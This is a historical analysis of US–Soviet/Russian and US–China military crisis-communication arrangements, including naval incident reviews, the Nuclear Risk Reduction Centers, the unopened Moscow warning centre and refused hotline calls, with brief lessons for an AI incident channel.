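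M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, persuaded the Americans to attend the review. He warned that the Soviet Union might treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation. He also argued that the review existed to deal with violations, so a series of violations was a reason to hold it. The Americans attended but refused the usual lavish hospitality outside the capital. Their Soviet hosts were offended and kept reminding them that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

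That complaint supports a common explanation that the agreement succeeded because professional sailors made it work. Smith attributes the short negotiation to naval staffs who treated it as a practical matter and kept it out of politics. McKinney reports Winkler's view that the agreement could not have survived without the yearly reviews and the use of naval attachés instead of foreign ministries. In his dissertation, Winkler concludes that the navies' own channels changed behaviour more than conventional diplomacy did. The sailors on both sides understood the same manoeuvres and bore the risk themselves.

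But the navies needed political leaders to reach an agreement. Admirals on both sides had tolerated dangerous harassment at sea for years. The talks began only after the foreign ministry relayed Soviet permission, and it took a presidential summit to finish them. Professional ties helped most when political leaders wanted the harassment to stop or did not much care about it. The navies could also give orders to every captain involved. Private companies run many of the most advanced AI systems, so a similar agreement on AI would need another way to ensure that complaints led to changes in behaviour.

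### The Black Sea collisions and Russian flights since 2014

On 12 February 1988, sixteen years after the agreement was signed, two Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American warships off the Crimean Peninsula, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The American ships were exercising innocent passage, the right of a foreign ship to cross a country's territorial waters peacefully. The incident was one of the most serious naval confrontations of the decade.

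The agreement covered only the high seas, so its rules did not clearly apply. The two sides also understood each other but disagreed about the law. The Americans meant to assert a right of innocent passage through Soviet territorial waters, which the Soviet captains meant to deny. The yearly review was still useful. At that summer's review, a Soviet admiral called such voyages "unnecessarily provocative", and the American representative, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989 the two governments settled the matter at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Moscow acknowledged the right of innocent passage, and Washington accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate it in those waters.

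Encounters with Russian forces since the annexation of Crimea in 2014 are more damaging to the agreement's reputation, because many took place in international waters and airspace. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, counted almost 40 potentially dangerous incidents between Russian and Western forces within months, according to *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes* (The Moscow Times). Some of these involved countries outside the 1972 agreement. On 12 April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft flew within about 30 feet of an American destroyer in the Baltic (Stowe-Thurston, 2016, *Cooperation Amidst Conflict*).

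The navies discussed such flights at a review that June. Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, said the Americans used the review to tell the Russians that this behaviour was "just not helpful" (Stars and Stripes, 2016). In February 2017 Russian aircraft made low passes near another destroyer, the USS *Porter*, in the Black Sea. One flew within 200 yards of the ship at more than 500 knots. That November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft.

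A protest ended the harassment around the KAL 007 search in 1983, but a protest in 2016 did not end the low flights. The pilots may have been following a policy of showing displeasure at Western forces near Russia, much as Soviet ships had done in the 1960s. If so, better communication between the navies could not have removed the cause. It could still help each side recognise such displays and avoid treating them as attacks.

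The navies continued the reviews with gaps, meeting in Rhode Island in July 2017 and in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the US Navy was still telling its commanders to collect reports of violations for the next review. In February 2026 the two countries agreed to restore high-level military dialogue, which had been suspended since 2021, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026) reported.

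## The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and the warning centre that never opened

Under the 1972 naval agreement, American and Soviet officers sent complaints through attachés and met once a year. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, with staff on duty day and night to exchange notifications. The centres opened in April 1988, and their staff have handled thousands of messages. In June 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where officers from both countries would work in the same building and share what their warning systems detected. The two governments hoped to open it within about a year, but they never did.

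### The senators and the Pentagon

The first centres grew out of a worry about third countries. On 10 March 1981 Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to General Richard Ellis, the head of the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Nunn asked what would happen if a third country or a terrorist group set off a nuclear weapon in the United States or the Soviet Union, and whether the victim could identify the attacker before retaliating against the wrong country. Soviet negotiators had raised a similar danger, which they called "provocative attacks", in 1970.

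A study group worked on the question for months, and Nunn flew to Omaha in July to hear the results. He later gave the Senate an unclassified summary, published in the Congressional Record excerpt *Excerpt from Senate Debate of S. 2248, DOD Authorization for FY 83* (1982). Both superpowers would have to improve their warning systems dramatically to identify the source of such an attack, and an attacker would not need a missile or bomber to deliver the weapon.

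On 13 May 1982 the Senate accepted an amendment from Nunn that told the Defense Department to study several remedies, including a multinational military crisis centre and a better hotline. His co-sponsors included John Warner, a Republican from Virginia, who had led the American side in the incidents-at-sea talks ten years earlier.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger replied in April 1983 with four proposals of his own, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984). He wanted to add facsimile machines to the hotline, connect the two militaries directly, give each government a faster data link to its embassy in the other's capital, and have all countries agree to consult after a nuclear incident involving terrorists. President Reagan accepted all four in May.

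The Pentagon rejected a multinational crisis centre as infeasible and called a Soviet–American one premature. Its officials feared that Soviet staff would use a centre for spying and disinformation. They thought it could become a "cumbersome, extra layer" that slowed decisions when speed mattered most. It would also give Moscow a legitimate way to involve itself in any crisis, including those that Soviet involvement would make more tense.

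Nunn and Warner had meanwhile assembled a working group that included Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser, and James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. In November 1983 the group welcomed the four proposals but argued that better equipment did not deal with the "crucial political aspects" of controlling a crisis. To deal with those, it said, each country needed to give specific people and offices the job of preventing crises. The group proposed centres in Washington and Moscow that would be open 24 hours a day and host liaison officers from the other side, as a step towards joint staffing.

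A Senate resolution of February 1984 endorsed the plan and listed what the centres might do. Their staff could exchange information, stay in close contact during a nuclear threat from a third party, and discuss each side's nuclear doctrine. Senators on the Foreign Relations Committee expected "very sensitive discussions and, even, negotiations". The State Department asked them to wait until the administration had explored its own four proposals more fully.

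### Did the crises of 1983 prompt the centres?

Two frightening events happened during this argument. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner KAL 007, killing all 269 people on board. In November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the steps towards using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials feared that it was cover for a real attack, although historians disagree about how seriously the leadership took that possibility.

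Neither the airliner shootdown nor the Able Archer exercise can have started the search for a remedy. Nunn wrote to Ellis two and a half years before the shootdown, and Reagan accepted Weinberger's proposals more than three months before it. The working group's report appeared twelve weeks after the shootdown and within two weeks of the exercise, but Nunn and Warner had set up the group a year earlier. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee explained in May 1984 why it considered the centres urgent, it cited regional wars, state-sponsored terrorism and strained relations with Moscow, but not the airliner or the exercise. The public learned of Soviet fears about Able Archer only years later.

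The crises may still have influenced Reagan. He wrote in his memoirs that he had realised many Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American attack, and this could have made him more receptive to a measure against misunderstanding. But he did not propose the centres to Moscow for another two years, so any effect was slow.

### Six days of talks

Reagan raised the idea with Mikhail Gorbachev at their Geneva summit in November 1985, three and a half years after Nunn's amendment. The longest delay was therefore in Washington, before the Soviet Union had a proposal to answer. None of the intervals used to compare these agreements measures this delay well, because "waiting time" begins only when one government makes a formal proposal to the other.

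The administration's reasons for waiting had weakened by then. In July 1984 it had signed the agreement to upgrade the hotline. The Pentagon had said that experience with a direct military link might eventually make a crisis centre acceptable, but Moscow showed little interest in the link. Nunn and Warner also kept pressing, and they supported the work of Blechman and Krepon. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Blechman and Krepon, 1986) argued for permanent institutions to reduce nuclear risk when arms control negotiations had stalled.

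The experts met informally on 5–6 May and 25 August 1986, then negotiated formally for three days in 1987. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense known for opposing most arms control, led the American side with Robert Linhard of the White House. Alexei Obukhov led the Soviet side. They reached an agreement in May 1987 and sent it to their leaders for approval, the White House announced in a statement (Reagan Library, 1987).

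US Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement on 15 September, 134 days after the negotiators had finished. Shevardnadze was in Washington for three days of talks on larger subjects, and the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord* described hopes that the signing would lead to treaties that cut nuclear weapons. The two governments had probably been waiting for a suitable occasion to sign. If so, the eleven months of negotiating time make the agreement look harder to reach than it was.

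Setting up the centres took 199 days. Shultz and Shevardnadze attended a ribbon-cutting at the State Department on 22 March 1988, according to the Reagan Library (1988), and the centres began work on 1 April. The negotiators had made setup easy by letting each government use an office in its own capital and staff it as it saw fit. They also chose the same types of facsimile machines and encryption devices as the hotline used, so technicians already knew how to operate them. The Soviet Union bought its set from the United States.

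### What the duty officers do

The American centre is in the State Department, and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. The first American director, H. Allen Holmes, kept his job as an assistant secretary of state, while a staff director from the State Department and a deputy from the Defense Department ran the centre from day to day. Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the deputy is traditionally an Air Force officer, and they suggest a similar pairing of diplomats and technical specialists for AI.

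The centres mostly send forms. Suppose the US Navy plans to test a long-range missile from a submarine in the summer of 1989. At least 24 hours before the launch, it gives the details to the centre in Washington. A duty officer fills in a form, in a format both governments have agreed, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. The centre sends the form by satellite, in English, to Moscow, where officers translate it and alert the people who watch for missiles. When a Soviet radar or satellite detects the launch, its crew can compare what they see with the form.

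The officers don't need to explain American policy or persuade anybody. If the missile comes from the wrong place or heads in the wrong direction, the form will not resolve the problem, but the leaders can use the hotline. The U.S. State Department's official history of the agreement describes the centres as a supplement to the hotline and ordinary diplomacy, not intended for managing crises.

The centres were thus much less ambitious than the ones Nunn and Warner had asked for. To get them, the senators gave up most of what they had wanted the centres to do in a crisis. The agreement did not provide for liaison officers or joint staff, and it did not task the centres with discussing doctrine or attacks by third parties. A government could volunteer extra information as a gesture of "good will". These limits answered the Pentagon's main objections, because Soviet officers would not work in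 an American office and a centre that only forwarded notifications could not interfere with a president's decisions.

### How later treaties gave the centres work

When the centres opened, they had very little compulsory work. The 1987 agreement listed only two kinds of notification, both about missile launches and both already required by the 1971 accidents agreement and the 1972 naval agreement. But it allowed the two governments to add to the list whenever they reached a new agreement.

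In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, and its inspectors needed a reliable way to announce their visits. On 31 May 1988, at a summit in Moscow, the two governments signed an agreement on missile launches. Its text, printed in Russian Life, required notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the domestic tests that the 1971 agreement had exempted.

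The centres next took on notices of military exercises. Under the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), each side announces one large exercise a year that involves heavy bombers. The START treaties and two treaties on underground nuclear tests added to the centres' work. Staff at the American centre also handled messages under European agreements on conventional forces and observation flights. After the Soviet Union broke up, they ran similar links to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, where Soviet missiles remained.

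Without the treaties, the centres' duty officers would have had little to do, and both governments might have cut the staff. The centres also made treaties easier to negotiate, because negotiators could name an existing channel instead of designing one. Frequent use kept the equipment tested and the staff in practice. The hotline, by contrast, has carried few messages other than tests.

By the American government's count, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications through the centres between 2011 and early 2023, or nearly six a day, under New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. Most were routine, such as notice that a missile or a bomber had moved. Both governments kept using the centres, but the count doesn't measure how many misunderstandings they prevented, since a crew that expects a missile test has no reason to report a false alarm.

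In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the centres' work to cyberattacks, so that either government could ask about an intrusion that seemed to come from the other's territory. According to American press reports, the Obama administration used this channel on 31 October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election, though some accounts say the warning was sent over the hotline. It differed from the usual messages because Washington already believed Russia was responsible and was trying to deter it, not clear up a misunderstanding.

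Russia suspended New START in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and stopped sending the treaty's notifications. In June the United States began withholding most of its own. Both governments said they would still give notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. New START expired on 5 February 2026, which permanently ended the duty to send its notifications. The 1988 and 1989 agreements have no end date and remain in force. Because they do not limit weapons, a government angry with its rival gains little by leaving them.

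### The Norwegian rocket

The 1988 agreement covered only American and Soviet missiles. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights, and Russian radars detected it. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the announcement apparently did not reach the radar crews.

The alarm seems to have reached the top of the chain of command before the military identified the rocket as harmless, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "little black case", the briefcase for authorising a nuclear launch, for the first time. Former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress that the Russians had shown "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness" but had not gone on full alert, according to the Nuclear Museum, which quotes both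 men.

People still disagree about how close Russia came to a mistake. A former CIA official called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", while Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, points to some evidence that the alarm did not reach Yeltsin's briefcase that day, as Russia Matters reports. The Russian military took the episode as proof that its system worked, because officers stopped the alarm in time. The former official's description is probably too strong, because relations between the two countries were fairly good and CIA analysts had pointed out in 1961 that a surprise attack was unlikely to begin with a single weapon.

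But the conditions behind the alarm were getting worse. The United States could detect a large attack with satellites a few minutes after launch and confirm it by radar about fifteen minutes before impact. Russia's warning system, inherited from the Soviet Union, had gaps in its coverage, so Russia could not be as sure when an alarm was false. Steinbruner argues in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* that this was a problem for the United States too, because American safety depended on Russian officers not mistaking a false alarm for an attack.

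On 2 September 1998, three years and seven months after the Norwegian rocket launch, Clinton and Yeltsin (1998), in *Joint Statement on the Exchange of Information on Missile Launches*, told their experts to prepare "as quickly as possible" a plan for sharing warning data. The opening of the statement, in the Public Papers of the Presidents for 1998, refers to the spread of missiles around the world and the danger of a launch caused by a false warning, but does not explain why the presidents acted then. The Norwegian rocket showed why a centre might be useful, but it does not explain the timing either.

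Steinbruner describes the preparation as minimal. The two governments had barely negotiated, President Clinton was facing impeachment, and Yeltsin was ill and losing authority. Russia's anger over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia halted the talks in the spring of 1999.

### The shared centre on paper

The two countries then tried the idea out because of fears that computers would fail at the start of 2000. From 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000, eighteen Russian officers worked beside Americans at a temporary centre on an air force base in Colorado. Both sides reported that they got on well. On 4 June 2000 Clinton and the new Russian president, Vladimir Putin, signed a memorandum to create a permanent centre in Moscow.

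The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), reproduced in the Public Papers of the Presidents, called for an American head and a Russian head with equal authority, and for officers from both countries to work the same shifts. Each side would share its detections of American and Russian missile launches, space launches, and launches by third countries that might be misinterpreted, in near real time where possible. For a missile, the data would include the time and place of launch, the general type of missile, its direction, and where and when its payload would come down.

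If the centre had been operating when the Norwegian rocket took off, American satellites might have detected the launch within minutes. American officers in Moscow would have passed the rocket's position and direction to the Russians beside them, who could have told their commanders that the American data showed one rocket heading away from Russia. Shared sensor data would also cover unexpected launches, which launch notifications miss because the sender describes only its own plans.

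Critics doubted that Russian commanders would believe the data. Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued at a seminar in 2001 that Moscow would not rely on American information during a period of tension, and that Washington should help Russia repair its own system (Fox News, 2015).

Steinbruner's criticism was more technical. To protect their secrets, both governments would process the data before sharing it and would not say which sensor had produced it. They would report whether there was one object or several, but not how many, and give no margin of error. A Russian officer would struggle to check such a report against Russian radar data, and an unexplained mismatch could create suspicion. Steinbruner expected the centre to be modestly helpful in normal times but worried most about a confrontation, when Russian forces would be under pressure to react quickly.

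These are good reasons to doubt that the centre would have stopped a panic during a severe crisis. They apply less to an event like the one in 1995, when relations were calm and Russian officers had good reason to welcome a second opinion.

### Tax, liability and interceptors

American and Russian officials planned to convert an old school north of Moscow into the warning centre for $7 million, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000). They expected operations to begin in June 2001 and to be complete that September, according to the White House's *Joint Statement* on cooperation with Russia.

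But the memorandum left two awkward questions for later. Article 9 postponed any agreement on taxes and customs duties until the two sides had designed the centre. Under Article 15, construction could not start until separate agreements were in force on liability (who would pay if something went wrong), a legal dispute that the negotiators had not yet tried to settle.

Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, told the 2001 seminar that the centre could open for testing at the end of 2002 if diplomats solved these problems within two months. Fox News described the issues as minor compared with the centre's hoped-for benefits, but American officials did not want to set a precedent that could cause trouble elsewhere.

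Politics also changed when George W. Bush became president in January 2001. He was more committed to missile defence than Clinton and suspicious of what Clinton's administration had agreed. His officials put the centre under review, along with much else. When Bush and Putin first met that June, the month the centre was due to open, the building stood empty on an overgrown lot and local teenagers were reportedly drinking there.

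In the autumn of 2006 the two governments settled a similar dispute over a plutonium disposal project, and American officials hoped to reuse the terms for the centre. By April 2007 an American plan to place ten missile interceptors in Poland had become a new obstacle. Two Russian officials said that Moscow would lose interest in the centre if the plan went ahead, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*. Russia did not want to reveal details of its warning system to a country that was building missile defences nearby. American officials were surprised and described the remaining issues as minor.

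Lawyers were still meeting about the centre in June 2008. A leaked U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), describes one day's talks in Moscow in unusual detail. The Russian delegation's leader, Alexander Bavykin, asked what damage the Americans were worried about. His American counterpart, John Arbogast, suggested that a drunken visitor could smash the computers, an accident could happen in the car park, or a design fault could make a terrorist attack more damaging to the neighbourhood.

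Bavykin accepted that the two governments would not sue each other, but he would not extend the same protection to American contractors. He said they should buy insurance and obey Russian law like anyone else on a building site. He thought the plutonium terms suited work with nuclear material, which the centre did not involve. He also said his ministry could not tell the Russian parliament that private firms would be immune. The deputy head of the American delegation was Jamison, who had hoped in 2001 for a solution within two months. The Americans took the question of contractors back to Washington, and the Russians needed to consult their finance ministry about tax.

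The memorandum's ten-year term was due to end on 4 June 2010 unless the two governments extended it. There was still no centre on 24 June, when Presidents Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised to continue work on sharing launch data (Collina 2010, *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification*).

Unresolved questions about tax and liability were enough to stop construction, but they don't fully explain the ten-year delay. The same governments settled such questions for the plutonium project, which was more contentious. They saw the warning centre as less urgent, and each pause in the legal talks left time for another quarrel about missile defence.

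### Two offices and one building

| | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Joint Data Exchange Center |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 15 September 1987 | 4 June 2000 |
| Opening | 1 April 1988 | Planned for June 2001; never happened |
| Site | One office in each capital | One shared building in Moscow |
| Staff | Each government's own | American and Russian officers on joint shifts |
| Main content | Each side's own plans and activities | What each side's warning sensors detect |
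| Left for later | Message formats, division of running costs | Tax, liability, equipment lists, procedures |

Both agreements left details for later, so unsettled details alone don't explain why the warning centre never opened. In 1987 the remaining questions concerned formats and running costs, which technicians could settle while others installed the equipment. The American centre was also in Washington, so the United States did not need Soviet permission to import a computer or hire a builder.

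Joint staffing was also possible, as the Colorado centre showed. That centre was temporary, it needed no new building, and nobody could postpone the date when the computers might fail. The permanent centre had no such deadline, and no treaty depended on it, whereas the INF Treaty required a channel for its notifications within months of the 1987 agreement.

The political setting favoured the earlier centres too. Reagan and Gorbachev were moving towards missile cuts, while Putin and Bush increasingly disagreed about missile defence. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of politics cleanly from that of design. But the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers later kept working through quarrels at least as bad as those that held up the shared centre, which suggests that an office already in use is harder to abandon than a plan. Two governments that want an AI channel quickly therefore have good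 reason to start with separate offices and add anything shared later.

A shorter set-up time might have made a difference in 2000. If the Moscow centre had opened in 199 days, as the 1988 centres did, its officers would have started work on 20 December 2000, a month before Bush took office. His administration could still have closed it, but would have had to send the officers home and explain why, whereas it could leave the empty school unused without making any decision.

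## US–China military hotlines and encounter rules since 1998

Between 1998 and 2015 the United States and China set up a telephone line between their leaders, yearly talks on safety at sea, a line between their defence ministries, and rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. They have usually finished the arrangements they started, whereas the United States and Russia never finished arranging their shared warning centre in Moscow. But even with the telephone lines in place, Chinese officials did not take American calls in several crises.

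### The two agreements of 1998

In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, which it regards as part of its territory, shortly before the island's presidential election. The United States, which sells Taiwan weapons, sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) traces the talks on a phone line between the two countries' leaders to this confrontation. President Bill Clinton and the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, endorsed the idea at a summit in Washington in October 1997. In April 1998 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan announced "a secure presidential phone-link".

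Unlike the 1963 Moscow–Washington hotline, the new line carried speech. A Chinese leader who answered a call therefore had to respond at once, perhaps before the rest of the leadership had agreed on a position.

In January 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. An encounter in October 1994 had shown the need for it, when the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* tracked a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea and China sent fighters towards the American aircraft. The agreement provides for yearly meetings and smaller working groups, where officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. It resembled the American–Soviet naval agreement of 1972 in its regular meetings but, unlike that agreement, contained no rules of conduct. An American officer who complained that a Chinese pilot had flown dangerously therefore could not cite a rule in the agreement that the pilot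 had broken.

### The Defense Telephone Link and the rules of 2014

American officials proposed a line between the two defence ministries in the early 2000s, but the two sides agreed on one only in February 2008. Freeman and McFarland note that the agreement followed a tense year. Early in 2007 China destroyed a satellite in a weapons test that scattered debris in orbit, and that November it refused to let American warships into Hong Kong ahead of a storm. These events may have helped the two sides reach agreement, but the proposal predated them by several years.

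A call on the Defense Telephone Link reportedly needs about 48 hours' notice. If the Moscow–Washington hotline had required the same notice, its first message of 10 June 1967 would have arrived after the fighting in Syria had ended. The 48-hour figure may apply more to routine calls than to emergencies, but no publicly known case shows the link working as quickly as the Moscow–Washington hotline did in 1967.

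In November 2014 President Barack Obama and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, announced two non-binding memoranda in Beijing, one on notifying each other of major military activities, such as large exercises, and the other on encounters between ships and aircraft. Xi had suggested both measures the year before. Freeman and McFarland date the memoranda to May 2014, which is probably wrong, and connect them with a dispute over hacking after Washington indicted Chinese hackers with alleged ties to the army. The indictments cannot have been the original reason for the memoranda, because Xi's suggestion came first. Dangerous encounters are a more plausible reason. In December 2013 a Chinese ship forced the American cruiser USS *Cowpens* to manoeuvre to avoid a collision, and in August 2014 a Chinese fighter flew very close to an American patrol aircraft.

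The memorandum on encounters added many of the rules that the 1998 agreement lacked. Under it, ships should keep a safe distance, communicate by radio and avoid simulated attacks. A 2015 annex covers aircraft and includes a rule that crews should avoid rude language and unfriendly gestures. Also in 2015, the two governments added video to the Defense Telephone Link and made it a channel for notices under the other memorandum.

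These rules did not end dangerous flying. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 coercive or risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China blames the American flights for the danger. Both governments still treat the rules as current, and at the yearly maritime meeting their officers review how each side has followed them.

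### Which calls China refused

Freeman and McFarland cite five incidents in which communication failed.

| Incident | How Americans tried to make contact | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade embassy bombing, May 1999 | Clinton called Jiang | Jiang refused the call for several days |
| Collision near Hainan, April 2001 | The US ambassador called the foreign ministry | No answer for 12 hours |
| Seizure of an underwater drone, December 2016 | The US Navy radioed the Chinese ship | The crew acknowledged the messages and ignored the request |
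| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | The defense secretary and the top US general tried to reach their counterparts | Neither got through |
| Chinese balloon, February 2023 | The defense secretary requested a call on the Defense Telephone Link | The defence minister refused |

Only one of these cases is a confirmed refusal to use the military hotline, the Defense Telephone Link, although commentators often describe it as broken. The link did not yet exist in 1999 or 2001, and the Americans seem not to have tried it in 2016.

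The Belgrade case is the clearest failure of communication between the leaders. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy and killed three Chinese citizens. Washington called it an accident, but many people in China believed it was deliberate. Jiang refused Clinton's call and suspended military contacts. The delay was serious, but Clinton was trying to apologise for something that had already happened, and neither side was about to attack the other.

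A more dangerous incident occurred on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided about 70 miles from Hainan, an island in southern China. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft made an emergency landing at a Chinese base, where the authorities detained its 24 crew members. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, tried to reach the foreign ministry through ordinary diplomatic contacts. The episode is therefore better evidence of how slowly the Chinese government responded than of how any hotline performed.

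The evidence for 2022 is harder to interpret. Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. By the American account, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could not reach their Chinese counterparts, though the unreturned calls may have been refusals or merely delays. China then announced on 5 August that it was cancelling calls between regional commanders, a round of defence policy talks and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement.

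Better communication might have changed little that week. President Joe Biden and Xi had spoken by telephone on 28 July, several days before the visit, and Taiwan was one of their main subjects. According to Freeman and McFarland, American officials later compared the events to "watching two trains on a collision path" and said that each government believed it was within its rights. The two sides disagreed about what was acceptable, as Carter and Brezhnev had over Afghanistan in 1979, and a call could have corrected little because there was little misunderstanding.

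The 2023 balloon incident is the one case in which both governments acknowledge that a call was refused. On 4 February, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was for surveillance, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refused a call from US Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin because, his ministry said, the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for talking. American officials had thought the link was meant for such incidents. Secretary of State Antony Blinken still met China's senior diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks later.

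### Milley's calls in 2020 and 2021

The Defense Telephone Link worked well in the autumn of 2020. Chinese officials feared that President Donald Trump would start a military crisis with China before the November election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, and assured him that the United States had no such plan. He called Li again in January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol, to say that the American government was stable.

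Freeman and McFarland attribute the contrast with 2023 to the two governments' different ideas of what counts as a crisis. In 2020 Beijing thought an American attack might be close and welcomed a call about American intentions. In 2023 it did not see the balloon as an emergency. A simpler explanation is that Milley was offering information that Chinese leaders badly wanted, whereas Austin's call would have required Wei to explain an embarrassing Chinese action. Both explanations suggest that China will answer when it is frightened but may not when it is accused. The American–Soviet hotline had a similar record.

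The success in 2020 also depended on nongovernment participants in unofficial (Track 2) talks, who helped bring China's fears to the Pentagon's attention. As far as the public record shows, Chinese commanders who feared an attack did not use the link to ask about it.

When journalists revealed Milley's calls in 2021, Trump accused him of treason. Milley told the Senate that Pentagon officials had known about the calls and that reassuring a nuclear-armed rival was part of his job. A less senior American officer might conclude that such a call is too risky to make.

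### Why Beijing distrusts crisis channels

Chinese critics compare rules for safe encounters to a seat belt for a speeding driver. An American captain who expects Chinese ships to behave predictably may sail closer to China, just as a driver who feels protected may go faster. The rules also imply that the American patrols are legitimate, when China wants them to stop. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, argued that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' territory.

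This objection applies more strongly to encounter rules than to hotlines, because a rule about how two ships should pass assumes that both have a right to be there. The objection also helps explain why the Soviet Union, whose own fleet operated worldwide, found the 1972 naval agreement easier to accept. In 2014, by contrast, most encounters between American and Chinese forces took place near China.

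Some Chinese strategists also recommend using crises to signal resolve and gain bargaining power, according to Freeman and McFarland. Chinese military thinkers have spent about 25 years developing ideas of "escalation control", under which China might deliberately raise tension to shape the outcome. On this view, China can refuse a call to show that it considers US actions unacceptable. Answering quickly would weaken the message and might calm the Americans before they had made a concession.

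Chinese officers may also lack the authority to answer. Information and orders in the Chinese system mostly flow downwards, and only the top leaders can decide what to tell a foreign government in a crisis. A lower-ranking officer who spoke to the Americans without instructions could face accusations of foreign influence. The leadership first has to consult parts of the party and state, which may take days. This explanation fits the 12-hour silence in 2001 better than the refusal in 2023, when the ministry had clearly decided what to say.

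Freeman and McFarland cite two Chinese scholars who point to the balance of military power. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the Soviet Union could negotiate with the United States as a military equal, but China cannot. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing values secrecy and puts building its ability to retaliate ahead of "reassurance and risk reduction". If military inequality is the main obstacle, China should become more willing to use crisis channels as its forces grow. The refusal in 2023, after many years of rapid military growth, is some evidence against this, although China's nuclear arsenal was still much smaller than America's.

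Finally, Beijing thinks the root of the danger is political and that Washington is treating a symptom. In its view, the United States does not accept the legitimacy of China's political system or respect what Beijing calls its "core interests", which include Taiwan. A defence ministry spokesman, Chen Xi, repeated a mild version of this in October 2026, when he said that military relations should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (China Military Online, *Chinese military to work with U.S. side to strengthen cooperation, manage differences*, 2026).

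### The American replies and Chinese supporters

Austin rejected the idea that the United States has to earn talks. He said dialogue was a necessity and not a reward at the same Singapore conference in 2023, where Li had declined to meet him. His argument is strongest where silence could itself cause a misreading. Freeman and McFarland recall that in 1950 China warned indirectly that it would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided North and South Korea. Washington never asked Beijing whether the warning was serious, and the result was a war between American and Chinese troops.

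Events after Pelosi's visit also weaken the comparison with seat belts. If American captains took risks because the maritime talks made them feel protected, they should have become more careful once China cancelled the talks. Yet two American cruisers sailed through the Taiwan Strait on 28 August 2022, just over three weeks later. One voyage is weak evidence, and Washington may have wanted to show that it would not yield. But it suggests that where American ships go depends more on political decisions than on safety talks.

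Freeman and McFarland largely accept that Beijing will not change its mind soon. They want Washington to stop relying on hotlines in a crisis and to build contacts that China is less likely to suspend. One model is the regular talks that American and Chinese officials began in the 1950s, although their governments did not recognise each other. The officials sometimes did little more than trade insults, but the talks continued quietly until Kissinger's visit to China in 1971, and they are credited with lowering the risk of war at several critical moments. Freeman and McFarland also suggest a permanent, non-political coordinator for China at the National Security Council, whom Chinese leaders could get to know over several presidencies.

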